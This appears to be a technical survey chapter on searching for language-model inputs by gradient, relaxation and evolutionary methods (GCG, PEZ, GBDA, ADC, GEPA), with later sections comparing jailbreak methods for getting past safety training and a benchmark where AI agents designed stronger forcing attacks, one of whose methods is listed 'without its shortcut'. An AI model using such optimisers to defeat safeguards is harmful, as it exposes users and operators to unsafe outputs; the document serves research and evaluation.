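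The filter also discards useful tokens. Cardoso and colleagues tried swapping in tokens to which the model assigned a high probability at a given position, regardless of their gradient. Many of these swaps improved the prompt even though the estimate ranked them near the bottom. Most of the tokens ranked that low were punctuation or formatting. The estimate may be noisier for a feature, which can depend on one particular token, than for an ordinary target sentence, which many different prompts could produce.

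Exact testing corrects bad estimates only for the swaps on the list, and it doesn't help when every one-token swap raises the loss. Suppose the prompt "Good morning" has a loss of 4 and "Guten Morgen" a loss of 1, while the mixtures "Guten morning" and "Good Morgen" both have a loss of 5. A search that changes one token at a time and accepts only improvements can't go through either mixture to reach the German greeting. If no other swap lowers the loss, "Good morning" is a local minimum.

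Cardoso and colleagues saw signs of this when they ran GCG several times from the same starting prompt, varying only the random choices. The typical gap between the best and worst result was 20% of the highest activation that ordinary text produced. They also compared two starting prompts, one written by the model and one made of random tokens. The model's text led to the better result in 62% of comparisons. They had chosen these two prompts as the best and worst of six in an earlier test, so 62% is a fairly small advantage.

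Wallace and colleagues had found the opposite with their short sequences, where random restarts all ended at a similar loss. Their task was easier because many different words can push a small classifier towards the wrong one of two labels. For harder targets, Cardoso and colleagues propose ADAPT, which starts with a beam search, develops several groups of prompts separately so that one early success can't dominate the search, and mixes gradient-guided swaps with tokens that the model predicts.

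### Keeping a continuous copy

The alternative to testing swaps is to optimise vectors and ensure they end up as tokens. One way is to train a soft prompt and project it onto the embedding table at the end, but *Hard Prompts Made Easy* reports that this strongly degrades performance. Training doesn't reward a vector for having a good token nearby. In the toy table, the loss rose when projection moved one vector to D, and in a real prompt projection moves the vector at every position at once.

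Projecting after every step avoids this loss but can stop the search. For example, a search that starts at A with a step size of 0.05 first moves to (1.1, 0.2). The nearest token is still A, so projection returns the search to A, and every later step repeats the first. Wallace and colleagues tried a version of this method and found that it converged more slowly than the swap estimate.

The algorithm in *Hard Prompts Made Easy*, which its authors call PEZ, keeps the progress that projection would erase, because it applies the gradient from the projected point to a continuous copy. With the same start and step size, it reaches D in three steps:

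| Step | Continuous vector | Nearest token | Token's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | A | 5 |
| 1 | (1.1, 0.2) | A | 5 |
| 2 | (1.2, 0.4) | A | 5 |
| 3 | (1.3, 0.6) | D | 2.42 |

The gradient is the same in all three steps because the program always computes it at A. The small moves add up until the vector is closer to D than to A. Researchers borrowed this method from the training of networks whose weights can take only a few values, where a continuous copy of the weights accumulates the small updates.

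Each step of PEZ takes one forward and one backward pass, with no candidates to test. Repeated projection can also work if each step is large enough to reach another token. In the film-review experiments of *Hard Prompts Made Easy*, repeated projection used step sizes of 1 to 10 and scored 87.6%, while PEZ used 0.1 to 0.5 and scored 88.1%. A soft prompt on the same model reached 93.4%, so the restriction to real tokens lowered the scores of both methods.

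PEZ can get stuck alternating between two tokens. The gradient at D is not zero, so the continuous vector keeps moving after D becomes the nearest token, and soon passes (2, 2). This does no harm with only four tokens in the table. If the table also contains F at (3, 4), the vector is closer to F than to D after another 13 steps, and the loss jumps back to 5. The gradient at F then pushes the vector back towards D, the gradient at D pushes it out again, and the cycle repeats. The published algorithm returns whichever token is nearest at the last step, which could be either one. A program can avoid returning the worse token by recording the best projected prompt it has seen.

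### Searching over probabilities

Continuous relaxation replaces the choice of a token with a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The model receives the average of all the embeddings, weighted by these probabilities. If $\pi_{iv}$ is the probability of token $v$ at position $i$, the input vector there is

$$\tilde e_i = \sum_v \pi_{iv}\, e_v$$

Such an average always lies between real embeddings, so it can't move far away from them as a soft prompt can. In the toy table, no blend of the four tokens comes closer to (2, 2) than D alone, so relaxation does no harm. But a perfect blend can consist of mediocre tokens. If the loss were the squared distance from (0, 0), an equal blend of A, at (1, 0), and C, at (−1, 0), would have a loss of 0, although each token alone would have a loss of 1.

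Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers*, introduced a method called GBDA that reduces this problem by adding noise. It stores a score $\Theta_{iv}$ for every token at every position. Before each forward pass, it adds a random number $\gamma_{iv}$ from the Gumbel distribution to each score, divides by a temperature $T$, and applies softmax:

$$\tilde\pi_{iv} = \frac{e^{(\Theta_{iv} + \gamma_{iv})/T}}{\sum_w e^{(\Theta_{iw} + \gamma_{iw})/T}}$$

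At a low temperature, almost all the weight goes to one token, chosen by the noise. If A and C have equal scores, the model receives nearly pure A about half the time and nearly pure C otherwise, so the average loss is close to 1 and the blend no longer looks perfect. The scores remain continuous, so gradient descent can still adjust them.

A sharper distribution brings the model's input closer to a single token but shrinks the gradient, as numbers from *Generalised Eigenvalue Geometry of Semantic Adversarial Attacks* (2026) help to show. With a vocabulary of 30,522 tokens, a score of 20 for one token and 0 for all others gives that token a probability of 0.99994. With a score of 10, its probability would be only 0.42, and the model would receive mostly a blend of the other tokens. But at 0.99994 the softmax function is almost flat. A small change in the score changes the probability by only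 about 0.00006 times as much, so the gradient is tiny and the token hardly ever changes.

When GBDA finishes, it draws real tokens from the learned distribution. *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (2024) describes how this step samples each position independently. This can spoil a good solution. For example, if "Good" and "Guten" are equally likely at one position, and "morning" and "Morgen" are equally likely at the next, half of the samples will mix the two languages. Drawing and testing many samples reduces the risk.

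Working with probabilities makes it easy to add other goals to the loss, and GBDA includes penalties for low fluency and for straying from the original meaning. The weights of these penalties need tuning. *SPARTA* (2025), which used GBDA to reword instructions for an image model, settled on 150 for meaning and 1 for fluency. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that the method can replace tokens but not easily insert or delete them. GBDA also has to store about a million scores for twenty GPT-2 tokens, while a soft prompt of the same length has 15,360 numbers.

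### Forcing the probabilities to become sparse

*Attacking Large Language Models with Projected Gradient Descent* (2024) drops the scores and the noise, and applies gradient descent directly to the probabilities. A gradient step usually produces invalid probabilities, so the algorithm then moves to the nearest valid distribution. For example, a step might change the probabilities of three tokens from (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) to (0.9, 0.3, −0.1), which add up to 1.1 and include a negative value. The correction subtracts 0.1 from the first two and sets the third to zero, which gives (0.8, 0.2, 0). This operation is also called projection, but its result is a valid set of probabilities, which may still be a blend of several tokens.

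Unlike softmax, which never produces an exact zero, this correction often sets token weights to zero. Most tokens soon drop out, and the few that remain are easier to turn into text. Dropped tokens can return if later gradient updates raise their weights.

A second correction limits how much blending remains, as measured by the Gini index, which is one minus the sum of the squared probabilities. The index is 0 for a single token, 0.32 for (0.8, 0.2, 0) and 0.67 for three equally likely tokens. If a position's index is too high, the algorithm pushes its probabilities away from the uniform distribution. The push must be strong enough that the prompt still works when the blends are converted to tokens, but not so strong that the search settles on a token too early. An implementation in *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025) bases the strength of the push on the difference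 between the blend's loss and the loss of the corresponding real tokens. To escape local minima, it also returns to the best earlier state after 100 steps without progress or, half the time, switches to a promising prompt from another search running alongside.

A similar relaxation had already appeared in ordinary text generation. *Controlled Text Generation as Continuous Optimization with Multiple Constraints* (2021) feeds the model only the most probable token at each position, but applies the resulting gradient to the full set of probabilities. This is the same trick that PEZ uses with vectors. To keep the probabilities valid, the method multiplies each one by a factor that depends on its gradient and then rescales them to sum to one:

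$$\pi_v \leftarrow \frac{\pi_v\, e^{-\eta g_v}}{\sum_w \pi_w\, e^{-\eta g_w}}$$

Here $g_v$ is the gradient for token $v$ and $\eta$ is the step size. Probabilities cannot become negative, so no projection is necessary, but they also never reach exactly zero.

Adaptive dense-to-sparse constrained optimisation (ADC), which *Claudini* (2026) groups with GBDA and projected gradient descent, moves gradually from blends of tokens to single tokens. It starts with weight spread across the whole vocabulary, then limits how many tokens can have nonzero weight at each position. The limit is loose while the model gets most of the target tokens wrong, and tightens as it gets more of them right. By the end most positions hold a single token, so a final projection changes little. However, the limit can tighten while the search is at a poor combination of tokens, leaving few blends through which to reach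 a better one.

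## How do evolutionary methods search without gradients?

Evolutionary methods need only a fitness score for each candidate input, not a gradient. The score can be a person's rating or the result of a test that a program passes or fails.

### The basic loop

An evolutionary search starts with a population of candidates, which may be random or handwritten, and repeats these steps:

1. Score every candidate for fitness.
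2. Select parents, favouring candidates with high fitness.
3. Combine parts of two parents into a new candidate (crossover).
4. Make a random change to the new candidate (mutation).
5. Add the new candidates to the population and drop the weakest.

Many evolutionary methods leave out crossover, but nearly all keep several candidates at once, which helps them avoid getting stuck in local optima. *Automatic Engineering of Long Prompts* (2023) tested a search that kept only one prompt. A language model rewrote a random sentence of the prompt, and the search kept the change only if performance improved. This search easily got stuck in local optima. Keeping a pool of the best prompts and refining a random one each time gave much better results.

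Hansen (2016), in *The CMA Evolution Strategy*, measures how much work an evolutionary search takes by the number of evaluations. For a prompt, one evaluation often means running the model on a whole set of examples. Thousands of evaluations are feasible if a program does the scoring, but rarely if people do. Scores also vary when the model samples its answers at random, so the search can keep a mediocre prompt by luck unless it tests the prompt more than once.

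### Shrinking the search space

Sun, Shao and colleagues (2022) evolved soft prompts for RoBERTa in *Black-Box Tuning for Language-Model-as-a-Service*. They assumed a service that keeps the model's weights secret but accepts vectors as input and returns the model's scores for the possible answers. Each soft prompt had 50 vectors of 1,024 numbers, or 51,200 numbers.

That is too many for a search without gradients. Merely measuring the slope of the loss along each of the 51,200 numbers would take 51,201 evaluations, and the whole budget was 8,000. Sun and colleagues therefore searched over a vector $z$ of only 500 numbers and used a fixed random matrix $A$ to turn it into a soft prompt:

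$$P = p_0 + A z$$

Here $p_0$ is a starting prompt, usually the embeddings of 50 random tokens. Measuring every slope would now take 501 evaluations. The search can reach only a small subset of all possible soft prompts, but earlier research suggested that such a subset would contain good ones. In that research, tuning a few hundred numbers, projected at random onto all of RoBERTa's weights, achieved 90% of the performance of full fine-tuning.

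One round of the search goes like this:

1. The optimiser proposes 20 versions of $z$.
2. The program multiplies each by $A$ and adds $p_0$, which gives 20 soft prompts.
3. The service runs the model on all the training examples with each soft prompt and returns the scores.
4. The program computes 20 losses from these scores.
5. The optimiser uses the losses to decide where to look next.

With 8,000 calls to the service, the search lasts 400 rounds.

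### How CMA-ES chooses the next candidates

The optimiser was CMA-ES, short for covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy. Between rounds, it stores a bell-shaped probability distribution instead of a population, and it draws a fresh population from this distribution each time:

$$z_k \sim m + \sigma\,\mathcal{N}(0, C)$$

The mean $m$ is the centre of the search, the step size $\sigma$ sets how widely the candidates spread, and the covariance matrix $C$ sets the shape of the spread. CMA-ES updates all three after every round.

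The new mean is a weighted average of the best candidates. The toy loss from earlier sections is the squared distance from (2, 2). With the mean at (1, 0) and a step size of 1, the optimiser might draw (1.5, 1), (2, 0), (0, 0.5) and (0.5, −1), which have losses of 1.25, 4, 6.25 and 11.25. Averaging the best two gives a new mean of (1.75, 0.5), and the loss at the mean falls from 5 to 2.31.

The step size $\sigma$ depends on the path of the mean over several rounds. If the mean keeps moving in the same direction, the steps are probably too short, so $\sigma$ grows. If successive moves cancel out, $\sigma$ shrinks.

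The covariance matrix changes to favour directions that have worked. In simplified form, with $y_i$ for the step from the old mean to the $i$-th best candidate (divided by $\sigma$), $w_i$ for its weight and $c$ for a small learning rate, the update is

$$C \leftarrow (1-c)\,C + c \sum_i w_i\, y_i y_i^\top$$

The full algorithm adds a similar term for the path of the mean. In the toy example, the two successful steps were (0.5, 1) and (1, 0), and with equal weights the sum is

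$$\begin{pmatrix} 0.625 & 0.25 \\ 0.25 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}$$

The positive 0.25 makes the next candidates slightly more likely to move both coordinates in the same direction.

The size of this matrix is another reason to search a small subspace. The matrix has 125,250 distinct entries for 500 numbers and would have 1.3 billion for 51,200. Even the smaller matrix probably changed little over 8,000 evaluations, so most of Black-Box Tuning's progress would have come from updating the mean and the step size.

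CMA-ES can use any score that ranks the candidates, but it works better with a finely graded one. With 32 training reviews, accuracy can take only 33 values, so many candidates tie. Sun and colleagues got much better results with log loss than with accuracy.

### Results against gradient training

Sun and colleagues tested Black-Box Tuning on seven classification tasks with 16 training examples per category. Its average score was 73.01, compared with 62.56 for a handwritten prompt, 63.46 for soft prompts trained by gradient descent and 78.88 for full fine-tuning.

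The paper also reports an average of 83.90 for Black-Box Tuning, which would beat full fine-tuning. For that result, the search on the three sentence-pair tasks began from a soft prompt already trained on MNLI, a large set of labelled sentence pairs. This raised the score on one of those tasks from 46.58 to 83.83. Full fine-tuning did not have this head start, while gradient-trained soft prompts did and averaged 74.42.

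Evolution surprisingly beat gradient descent on the same kind of soft prompt. Gradient descent lowered the training loss faster, so Sun and colleagues suspect that it overfitted the few training examples. On film reviews it scored 68.23, while the handwritten prompt alone scored 79.82. But gradient descent could adjust 51,200 numbers, while Black-Box Tuning, the evolutionary method, could adjust only 500 and tended to generalise worse with 1,000. The advantage may therefore come more from the small subspace than from evolution. Running gradient descent in the same 500 dimensions would help to settle this.

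*Derivative-Free Optimization for Low-Rank Adaptation in Large Language Models* (Jin, Liu and Tan, 2024) gives a slightly lower average for Black-Box Tuning, 71.90, and lists its successor, BBTv2, at 79.01, about level with full fine-tuning. BBTv2 evolves vectors at every layer, so the service would have to accept inputs throughout the network, which is more access than a black box normally allows.

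Bayesian optimisation can also search vectors without gradients. It fits a statistical model to the scores so far and uses that model to pick the next candidate. Zhu, Zhao and colleagues use it in *Navigating Solution Spaces in Large Language Models through Controlled Embedding Exploration* to adjust the embedding of a single token, with the aim of improving a model's reasoning.

### Evolving a collection of different answers

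While Black-Box Tuning looks for one good prompt, quality-diversity search looks for many good solutions that differ from one another. It divides possible behaviours into cells and keeps an archive of the best solution found for each cell, so a new candidate competes only with candidates that behave similarly.

Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Parameter-Efficient Neuroevolution for Diverse LLM Generation*, built a system of this kind called QD-LLM. Each archive entry pairs a soft prompt with the text that a frozen model wrote from it. The soft prompt has eight vectors of 4,096 numbers, or 32,768 in total. (The length is puzzling, because the main test used Meta's Llama-3-70B, whose own embeddings have 8,192 numbers.)

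In that test the model wrote Python code for HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. The archive sorted solutions into 1,024 cells by the code's meaning, length, complexity and style. For a function that finds the common elements of two lists, it contained one solution that used sets, one that called itself repeatedly, one that filtered a list and one that used a counting library. Fitness was 1 if the code passed its tests and 0 otherwise.

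QD-LLM produces new soft prompts in three ways. It can blend the vectors of two parents, while also asking the model to combine their texts. It can add random noise. Or it can try eight tiny random changes, observe how each affects the output's behaviour, and move towards a sparsely filled part of the archive. The search runs in all 32,768 dimensions with a budget of only 500 evaluations. This is probably enough because the search only needs vectors that lead to something new, not the best ones.

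The table shows the average results on HumanEval. The QD-Score is the sum of the fitness values in the archive.

| Method | QD-Score | Cells filled |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary random sampling | 14.2 | 19% |
| QDAIF (a language model judges quality and variety) | 18.6 | 28% |
| CMA-ME (soft prompts evolved in the style of CMA-ES) | 19.8 | 30% |
| QD-LLM without evolved vectors | 22.1 | 35% |
| QD-LLM | 26.3 | 41% |

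The paper's main claims are that QD-LLM achieves a 41% higher QD-Score than QDAIF and fills 46% more cells. Its QD-Score is 33% higher than that of CMA-ME, which also evolves soft prompts. Without evolved vectors, QD-LLM would still beat QDAIF by 3.5 points, so the vectors account for a little over half of its 7.7-point lead.

The archive also seems useful as training data. A smaller model that Guo and colleagues trained on its solutions solved 68.2% of held-out problems, compared with 63.0% after training on QDAIF's solutions. For GPT-4, which accepts only text, they projected each evolved vector to the nearest token, and QD-LLM still beat the best alternative by 27%.

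However, several of the paper's figures are inconsistent. It reports 590 model calls per run, but its targeted mutations take nine extra calls each and make up 35% of the 500 evaluations, which would add about 1,575 calls. This undermines its claim of a higher score per dollar. If 41% of the 1,024 cells are full, the archive holds about 420 programs, so a QD-Score of 26.3 would mean that nearly all of them fail their tests, unless the score is on a different scale. QD-LLM does clearly better in a direct comparison on HumanEval. But in the paper's test across all benchmarks, a difference in average rank must reach 2.12 to be significant, and QD-LLM is only 1.38 ahead of CMA-ME and 1.75 ahead of QDAIF. The paper correctly reports that the difference from CMA-ME isn't significant, but wrongly reports that the difference from QDAIF is.

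### Genetic search over tokens

A genetic algorithm can also evolve prompts made of real tokens. Mutation replaces, inserts or deletes a token, and crossover might join the first eight tokens of one parent prompt to the last twelve of another.

Crossover can help with the German greeting from the previous section, where single-token changes could not turn "Good morning" into "Guten Morgen" because both mixtures, "Guten morning" and "Good Morgen", had a higher loss. Crossover can combine "Guten" from one mixture with "Morgen" from the other, but only if selection lets these weaker candidates survive long enough. It can also turn "Good morning" and "Guten Morgen" into the two worse mixtures.

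The main weakness of evolutionary methods is that they mutate prompts at random. If 200 of the two million possible token swaps in a 20-token prompt would improve it, a random swap has a 1 in 10,000 chance of helping. One remedy is to shrink the vocabulary. The survey *When Large Language Model Meets Optimization* (2024) describes ClaPS, a black-box method that uses clustering and pruning to keep only tokens that affect the model's predictions, then searches among those.

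### EPO: gradients propose, selection decides

With white-box access, gradients can narrow the choice of mutations. Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024), in *Fluent dreaming for language models*, combined the swap estimates of greedy coordinate gradient with an evolving population, and called the result evolutionary prompt optimisation (EPO). They wanted readable prompts that strongly activate a chosen part of a model, such as a single neuron, or that make a chosen token likely. The fitness of a prompt $t$ is

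$$L_\lambda(t) = f(t) - \lambda H(t)$$

where $f$ is the strength of the effect and $H$ is the logarithm of the prompt's perplexity. A large $\lambda$ favours fluent text. Since no single value suits every purpose, EPO has eight places in its population, each with its own $\lambda$ between 0.1 and 10. Each round has four steps:

1. For each of the eight prompts, compute the gradient and list the 512 most promising tokens at every position.
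2. Make 32 copies of each prompt and change one token in each copy, using the lists.
3. Measure the effect and the perplexity of all 256 new prompts.
4. Fill each place with the new prompt that has the highest fitness for that place's $\lambda$.

One prompt may fill several places. Forbidding this made the results substantially worse. There is no crossover.

One experiment searched for prompts that make the open model Pythia-12B predict "dog" as the next token. The program rejected any prompt that contained the word, because otherwise the prompts often just repeated it. The table shows three of the resulting prompts, with their fitness for three values of $\lambda$. The effect is the model's score for "dog" minus its score for the highest-scoring other token, both before softmax, so a positive number means that "dog" is the most likely next token.

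| Prompt | Effect | Perplexity | λ = 0.1 | λ = 1 | λ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "animaux can range from those that can quickly rile your" | 1.13 | 94 | 0.68 | −3.41 | −44.3 |
| "canine not running is shown by 1. >The" | 3.24 | 208 | 2.71 | −2.10 | −50.1 |
| "canine" followed by a jumble of words and code symbols | 4.57 | 6,718 | 3.69 | −4.24 | −83.6 |

The jumble has the highest fitness when $\lambda$ is 0.1, the other "canine" prompt when $\lambda$ is 1, and the "animaux" prompt when $\lambda$ is 10. No prompt in the table beats another on both effect and fluency. Such a set is called a Pareto frontier, and a person can choose from it after the search instead of fixing $\lambda$ beforehand.

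EPO often gets stuck in local minima, typically when a word consists of two tokens and changing either one alone spoils the word. To escape, it periodically deletes all but one prompt and rebuilds the population from that prompt. Results still depend heavily on chance. In 60 runs on a neuron that responds to phrases like "for example", the highest activation in each run ranged from 2.4 to 10.2.

The runs produced triggers that a search through ordinary text would probably miss, such as "ie for example" and the misspelling "exmaple". Requiring fluent prompts reduces this advantage. When Thompson and colleagues targeted random directions in the model's activations and counted only prompts about as fluent as normal text, EPO did slightly worse than picking the best passages from 100 million tokens of existing text.

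Researchers have since added other models to the search, partly to use EPO for auditing. *ContextBench* (2025) introduces two variants. Cardoso and colleagues explain that one periodically uses a language model to write variations of the current prompts. The other keeps the tokens with the highest activation and uses a second model to rewrite the text around them.

### Letting a language model write the mutations

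A language model can also do all of the mutation and crossover. In *Language Model Crossover* (2023), the program puts several parent texts into one prompt and treats whatever the model writes next as their offspring. This works for sentences, equations and Python code.

EvoPrompt uses the same idea to improve instructions. The textbook chapter *Synergies with Generative AI* gives an example of two prompts for labelling a text's sentiment. One describes the model as a "categorizer", and the other is an instruction to choose a label from a list. The language model merges them, then rewrites the result as "Determine the sentiment of the given sentence and assign a label from ['negative', 'positive']." On 22 difficult tasks with GPT-3.5, the genetic version of EvoPrompt improved scores by 2.5% on average, and another version by 3.5%. *MOPrompt* (2025) likewise uses a single request to a language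 model for both crossover and mutation.

Promptbreeder evolves both task prompts and the instructions for mutating them. Each task prompt has a mutation prompt, such as "Change this instruction to make it more fun", which the language model sometimes rewrites. On a test of recognising hate speech, the evolved prompts reached 89% accuracy, compared with 80% for a handwritten one.

These methods need only text access to the model, and they produce readable prompts. A mutation can change a whole sentence without breaking its grammar, which avoids EPO's two-token problem. However, the search space is smaller, because the search can find only prompts that a language model is likely to write. A model asked to improve an instruction is unlikely to suggest a misspelling such as "exmaple".

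### GEPA and reinforcement learning

A score measures how well a prompt did but doesn't show what went wrong. *GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) runs a prompt on a few examples and collects the model's reasoning, answers, scores and any written feedback, such as compiler error messages. The language model that writes the mutations reads all this and proposes a revised prompt. If the revision scores better on the same examples, GEPA adds it to the population and tests it on a larger validation set.

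GEPA picks the next prompt to revise at random from those with the top score on at least one validation example, favouring prompts that lead on more examples. A prompt that handles one unusual case well can therefore be chosen even if its average isn't the best. On four tasks, this rule led to an average score of 61.28, compared with 54.89 when the system always revised the prompt with the best average.

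Agrawal and colleagues compared GEPA with GRPO, a common reinforcement-learning method that changes the model's weights. Both started from Qwen3-8B with simple prompts. GRPO had 24,000 rollouts per task, each consisting of one attempt at the task and its scoring.

| Task | Start | GRPO | GEPA | GEPA's rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (questions that need several documents) | 42.33 | 43.33 | 62.33 | 6,871 |
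| HoVer (checking claims against documents) | 35.33 | 38.67 | 52.33 | 7,051 |
| IFBench (following precise instructions) | 36.90 | 35.88 | 38.61 | 3,593 |
| PUPA (protecting private data) | 80.82 | 86.66 | 91.85 | 2,426 |
| AIME-2025 (competition mathematics) | 27.33 | 38.00 | 32.00 | 1,839 |
| LiveBench-Math | 48.70 | 51.26 | 51.95 | 1,839 |
| Average | 45.23 | 48.91 | 54.85 | 3,936 |

GEPA's average lead of six points over GRPO comes almost entirely from HotpotQA and HoVer, and over the other four tasks it averages only 0.65 points. This may be because a written instruction can easily convey a search strategy that GRPO has to discover through trial and error. For HotpotQA, the original instruction for the system's second document search was a single line listing the fields to read and produce. GEPA's version explains that the search should look for what the first one missed, and gives examples.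 GRPO did better on AIME, where a better description of the task probably helps less.

The paper's claim of "up to 35x fewer rollouts" is based only on the 678 rollouts that GEPA needed to find its best prompt for IFBench. Over complete runs, GEPA used between 3 and 13 times fewer rollouts than GRPO. GEPA also gets more information from each rollout, because GRPO learns only from the score. GRPO trained a small set of added weights, but Agrawal and colleagues report a similar result when it trained all of the model's weights.

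GEPA has an optional crossover step that combines prompts from separate lines of descent. This step raised GPT-4.1 Mini's average score from 65.22 to 66.36 but lowered Qwen3-8B's from 54.85 to 52.40. Prompts that GEPA optimised on Qwen3-8B transferred well to GPT-4.1 Mini, raising its average by 9 points without any changes, compared with 12 points for prompts optimised on GPT-4.1 Mini directly.

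## Which search works best for the same amount of computing?

Nearly every method described so far comes from a paper in which it beats earlier methods. These results don't give a single ranking, because the papers use different amounts of computing, often leave rival methods at their default settings, and measure success differently.

### Why published comparisons mislead

A search that gets more attempts looks better even if each attempt is no more effective. If one attempt succeeds 1% of the time, the chance of at least one success in 90 independent attempts is $1 - 0.99^{90}$, or about 60%. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) gives this example in a comparison of eight methods for getting past models' safety training. On Vicuna, an early open chat model, repeated rewording succeeded for 64% of requests and a fictional framing for 32%, but rewording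 could collect up to 25 responses per request and the fictional framing only one. When each could collect five, the fictional framing led by 50 percentage points. For that second comparison, the researchers also cut rewording from five separate searches to one, so the number of responses may not explain the whole reversal.

Searches that make the same number of attempts can use different amounts of computation. One step of greedy coordinate gradient (GCG) runs the model on many candidates, while filling in a template takes a single run. Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, therefore count floating-point operations, which are basic arithmetic steps. On an 8-billion-parameter model without safety training, GCG and templates both succeeded on every request within ten steps, but they estimate that GCG needed over six times as much computation to succeed on half of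 the requests. This count still leaves out work done before the search began. *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (2024) points out that a look-up table of finished inputs would appear to need no computation.

A shared limit can also suit some methods better than others. *No Loss, No Gain* (2025) limited each rival method to about 300 candidate prompts, although one of them, OPRO, is normally allowed around 1,600.

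The choice of judge (the program or model that decides whether an output counts as a success) can completely change a ranking. Nguyen and colleagues tried translating requests into languages with little training data. This method ranked first of eight, with a 96.0% success rate, when a program counted every response without a stock refusal phrase as a success. It ranked last, at 2.7%, when a language model judged whether responses were specific and convincing. On Vicuna, 31 of the 50 responses they reviewed only translated the request back into English.

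Language models are not reliable judges either. The judges in *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) did only slightly better than chance on average on 6,442 outputs that people had checked. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) describes a method whose success rate was higher on Claude 3.5 Sonnet than on Claude Haiku when fixed rules were used to judge the outputs (40% against 24%), but lower when ChatGPT was the judge (36% against 64%). In *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (2025), which covers ten methods and 25 models, the gap between two common judges varied with both the method and the model, so the choice of judge can distort comparisons.

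### A benchmark with random targets

In the *Claudini* benchmark, each target is a sequence of ten tokens drawn at random from the vocabulary, and the search must find 15 input tokens that make the model produce it. The input contains no other text. The score is the loss on targets that the methods' designers had not used, so the benchmark needs no judge.

Random targets isolate the quality of the optimiser because they offer few shortcuts. If the target is "Die Hauptstadt von Frankreich ist", any input that makes the model write German makes the target more likely, and the model can predict much of the sentence from its opening words. Some methods exploit this by giving extra weight to the first target token. In a random sequence, one token doesn't help the model predict the next, so the search has to force all ten tokens.

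To compare the optimisers alone, the researchers removed features with other purposes, such as rewards for fluent text and penalties for refusals. A method that ranks low here can therefore still work well for its intended purpose.

Every search gets $10^{17}$ operations. A forward pass takes about two operations per parameter per token, so a 7-billion-parameter model with 25 tokens needs

$$2 \times 7 \times 10^9 \times 25 = 3.5 \times 10^{11}$$

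operations. A backward pass costs twice as much. The budget therefore pays for about 286,000 forward passes, 95,000 gradients, or 555 rounds of GCG with 512 candidates each.

### The ranking by family

The benchmark covers 33 published methods. The table shows the average loss for some of them, including most of the token searches from earlier sections. I-GCG is a 2024 refinement of GCG, and the table lists it with a gradient adjustment called LSGM. LLS is a genetic algorithm.

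| Method | Family | Llama-2-7B | Gemma-2-2B | Average of five models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I-GCG with LSGM | Token swaps | 3.41 | 2.15 | 3.23 |
| GCG | Token swaps | 4.15 | 1.78 | 4.43 |
| AutoPrompt | Token swaps | 7.55 | 6.47 | 9.24 |
| Projected gradient descent | Continuous | 3.54 | 1.88 | 4.44 |
| ADC | Continuous | 6.63 | 0.27 | 4.47 |
| GBDA | Continuous | 12.15 | 7.08 | 11.01 |
| PEZ | Continuous | 10.86 | 3.66 | 11.21 |
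| LLS | No gradients | 8.66 | 9.97 | 10.51 |

The published formula adds up the losses of the ten target tokens, but the values only make sense as averages per token. A model that gave 150,000 tokens equal probability would have a loss of 11.9 on each target token.

Methods that use gradients to choose token swaps did best and had the eight lowest averages at default settings. The best continuous methods were about level with plain GCG. But the differences within each family are much larger than the gap between the two families, since both include methods with averages of about 16 or more.

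Searches without gradients did far worse. Even the best of them, LLS, had an average more than twice GCG's, and lower is better. Computing gradients reduces the number of candidates GCG can test within the budget by only about 1%, to about 284,000. This comparison matters only to someone with white-box access.

Two methods meant to be faster than the original GCG performed worse. ACG, which its developers advertised as 38 times faster, averaged 6.43, and Faster-GCG averaged about 10.8. Both may depend on settings that suit ordinary targets.

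Tuning also changes the results. The researchers ran Optuna, a program that searches for good settings, for 100 trials on each of 25 methods. Tuned GCG averaged 3.26, about the same as the best later methods with their default settings. Many published improvements on GCG may therefore be no larger than the gain from tuning GCG. But the researchers tuned the methods only on Qwen-2.5-7B, and the settings did not always work well on other models. Tuning improved ADC on Qwen-2.5-7B from 8.62 to 5.24, but worsened its five-model average from 4.47 to 6.03.

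### Search algorithms designed by AI agents

The researchers also had AI agents design new search algorithms. An agent read the existing methods and their results, wrote a new method as a Python program, ran it, and used the result to plan the next one. The main agent, Claude Opus 4.6, did this for 100 experiments, moving from Qwen-2.5-7B to Llama-2-7B and then Gemma-7B when progress stalled.

This table gives losses on new targets for Qwen-2.5-7B. The last column converts each loss into a typical probability for a single target token.

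| Method | Test loss | Probability per token |
|---|---|---|
| Strongest baseline (I-GCG with LSGM) | 4.02 | 1.8% |
| The same baseline, tuned by Optuna | 2.45 | 8.6% |
| Best method by GLM-5.1 | 3.64 | 2.6% |
| Best method by GPT-5.5, without its shortcut | 2.10 | 12% |
| Best method by Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.26 | 77% |
| Best method by Kimi K2.6 | 0.24 | 79% |

Claude and Kimi arrived at essentially the same algorithm. It combines ADC, the continuous relaxation that moves gradually from blends of tokens to single tokens, with the gradient adjustment from I-GCG. Each part of a transformer layer adds its result $F(h)$ to the vector $h$ that it receives. In the backward pass, the gradient $g$ therefore returns by two routes, one straight through the addition and one through $F$. LSGM shrinks the second contribution by a factor $\gamma$:

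$$\nabla_h L \approx g + \gamma\, J^\top g$$

Here $J$ is the matrix of derivatives of $F$, and the formula is exact when $\gamma = 1$. I-GCG uses 0.5, while the agents settled on milder values of 0.85 and 0.70. With these values, the search deliberately follows a slightly wrong gradient. How much this helps depends on the rest of the algorithm. Training loss fell to 0.54 with Claude's early versions of ADC with LSGM, but fell only to 8.66 with its version of projected gradient descent with LSGM.

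Claude's best method averaged 1.85 over five models, compared with 2.51 for the best tuned baseline, but it was not better on every model. It did well on Llama-3-8B, which the agent had never used. On Llama-2-7B it did worse than tuned GCG (4.49 against 3.05), even though 44 of the 100 experiments had targeted that model. On Gemma-2-2B it did worse than ADC with default settings (1.41 against 0.27).

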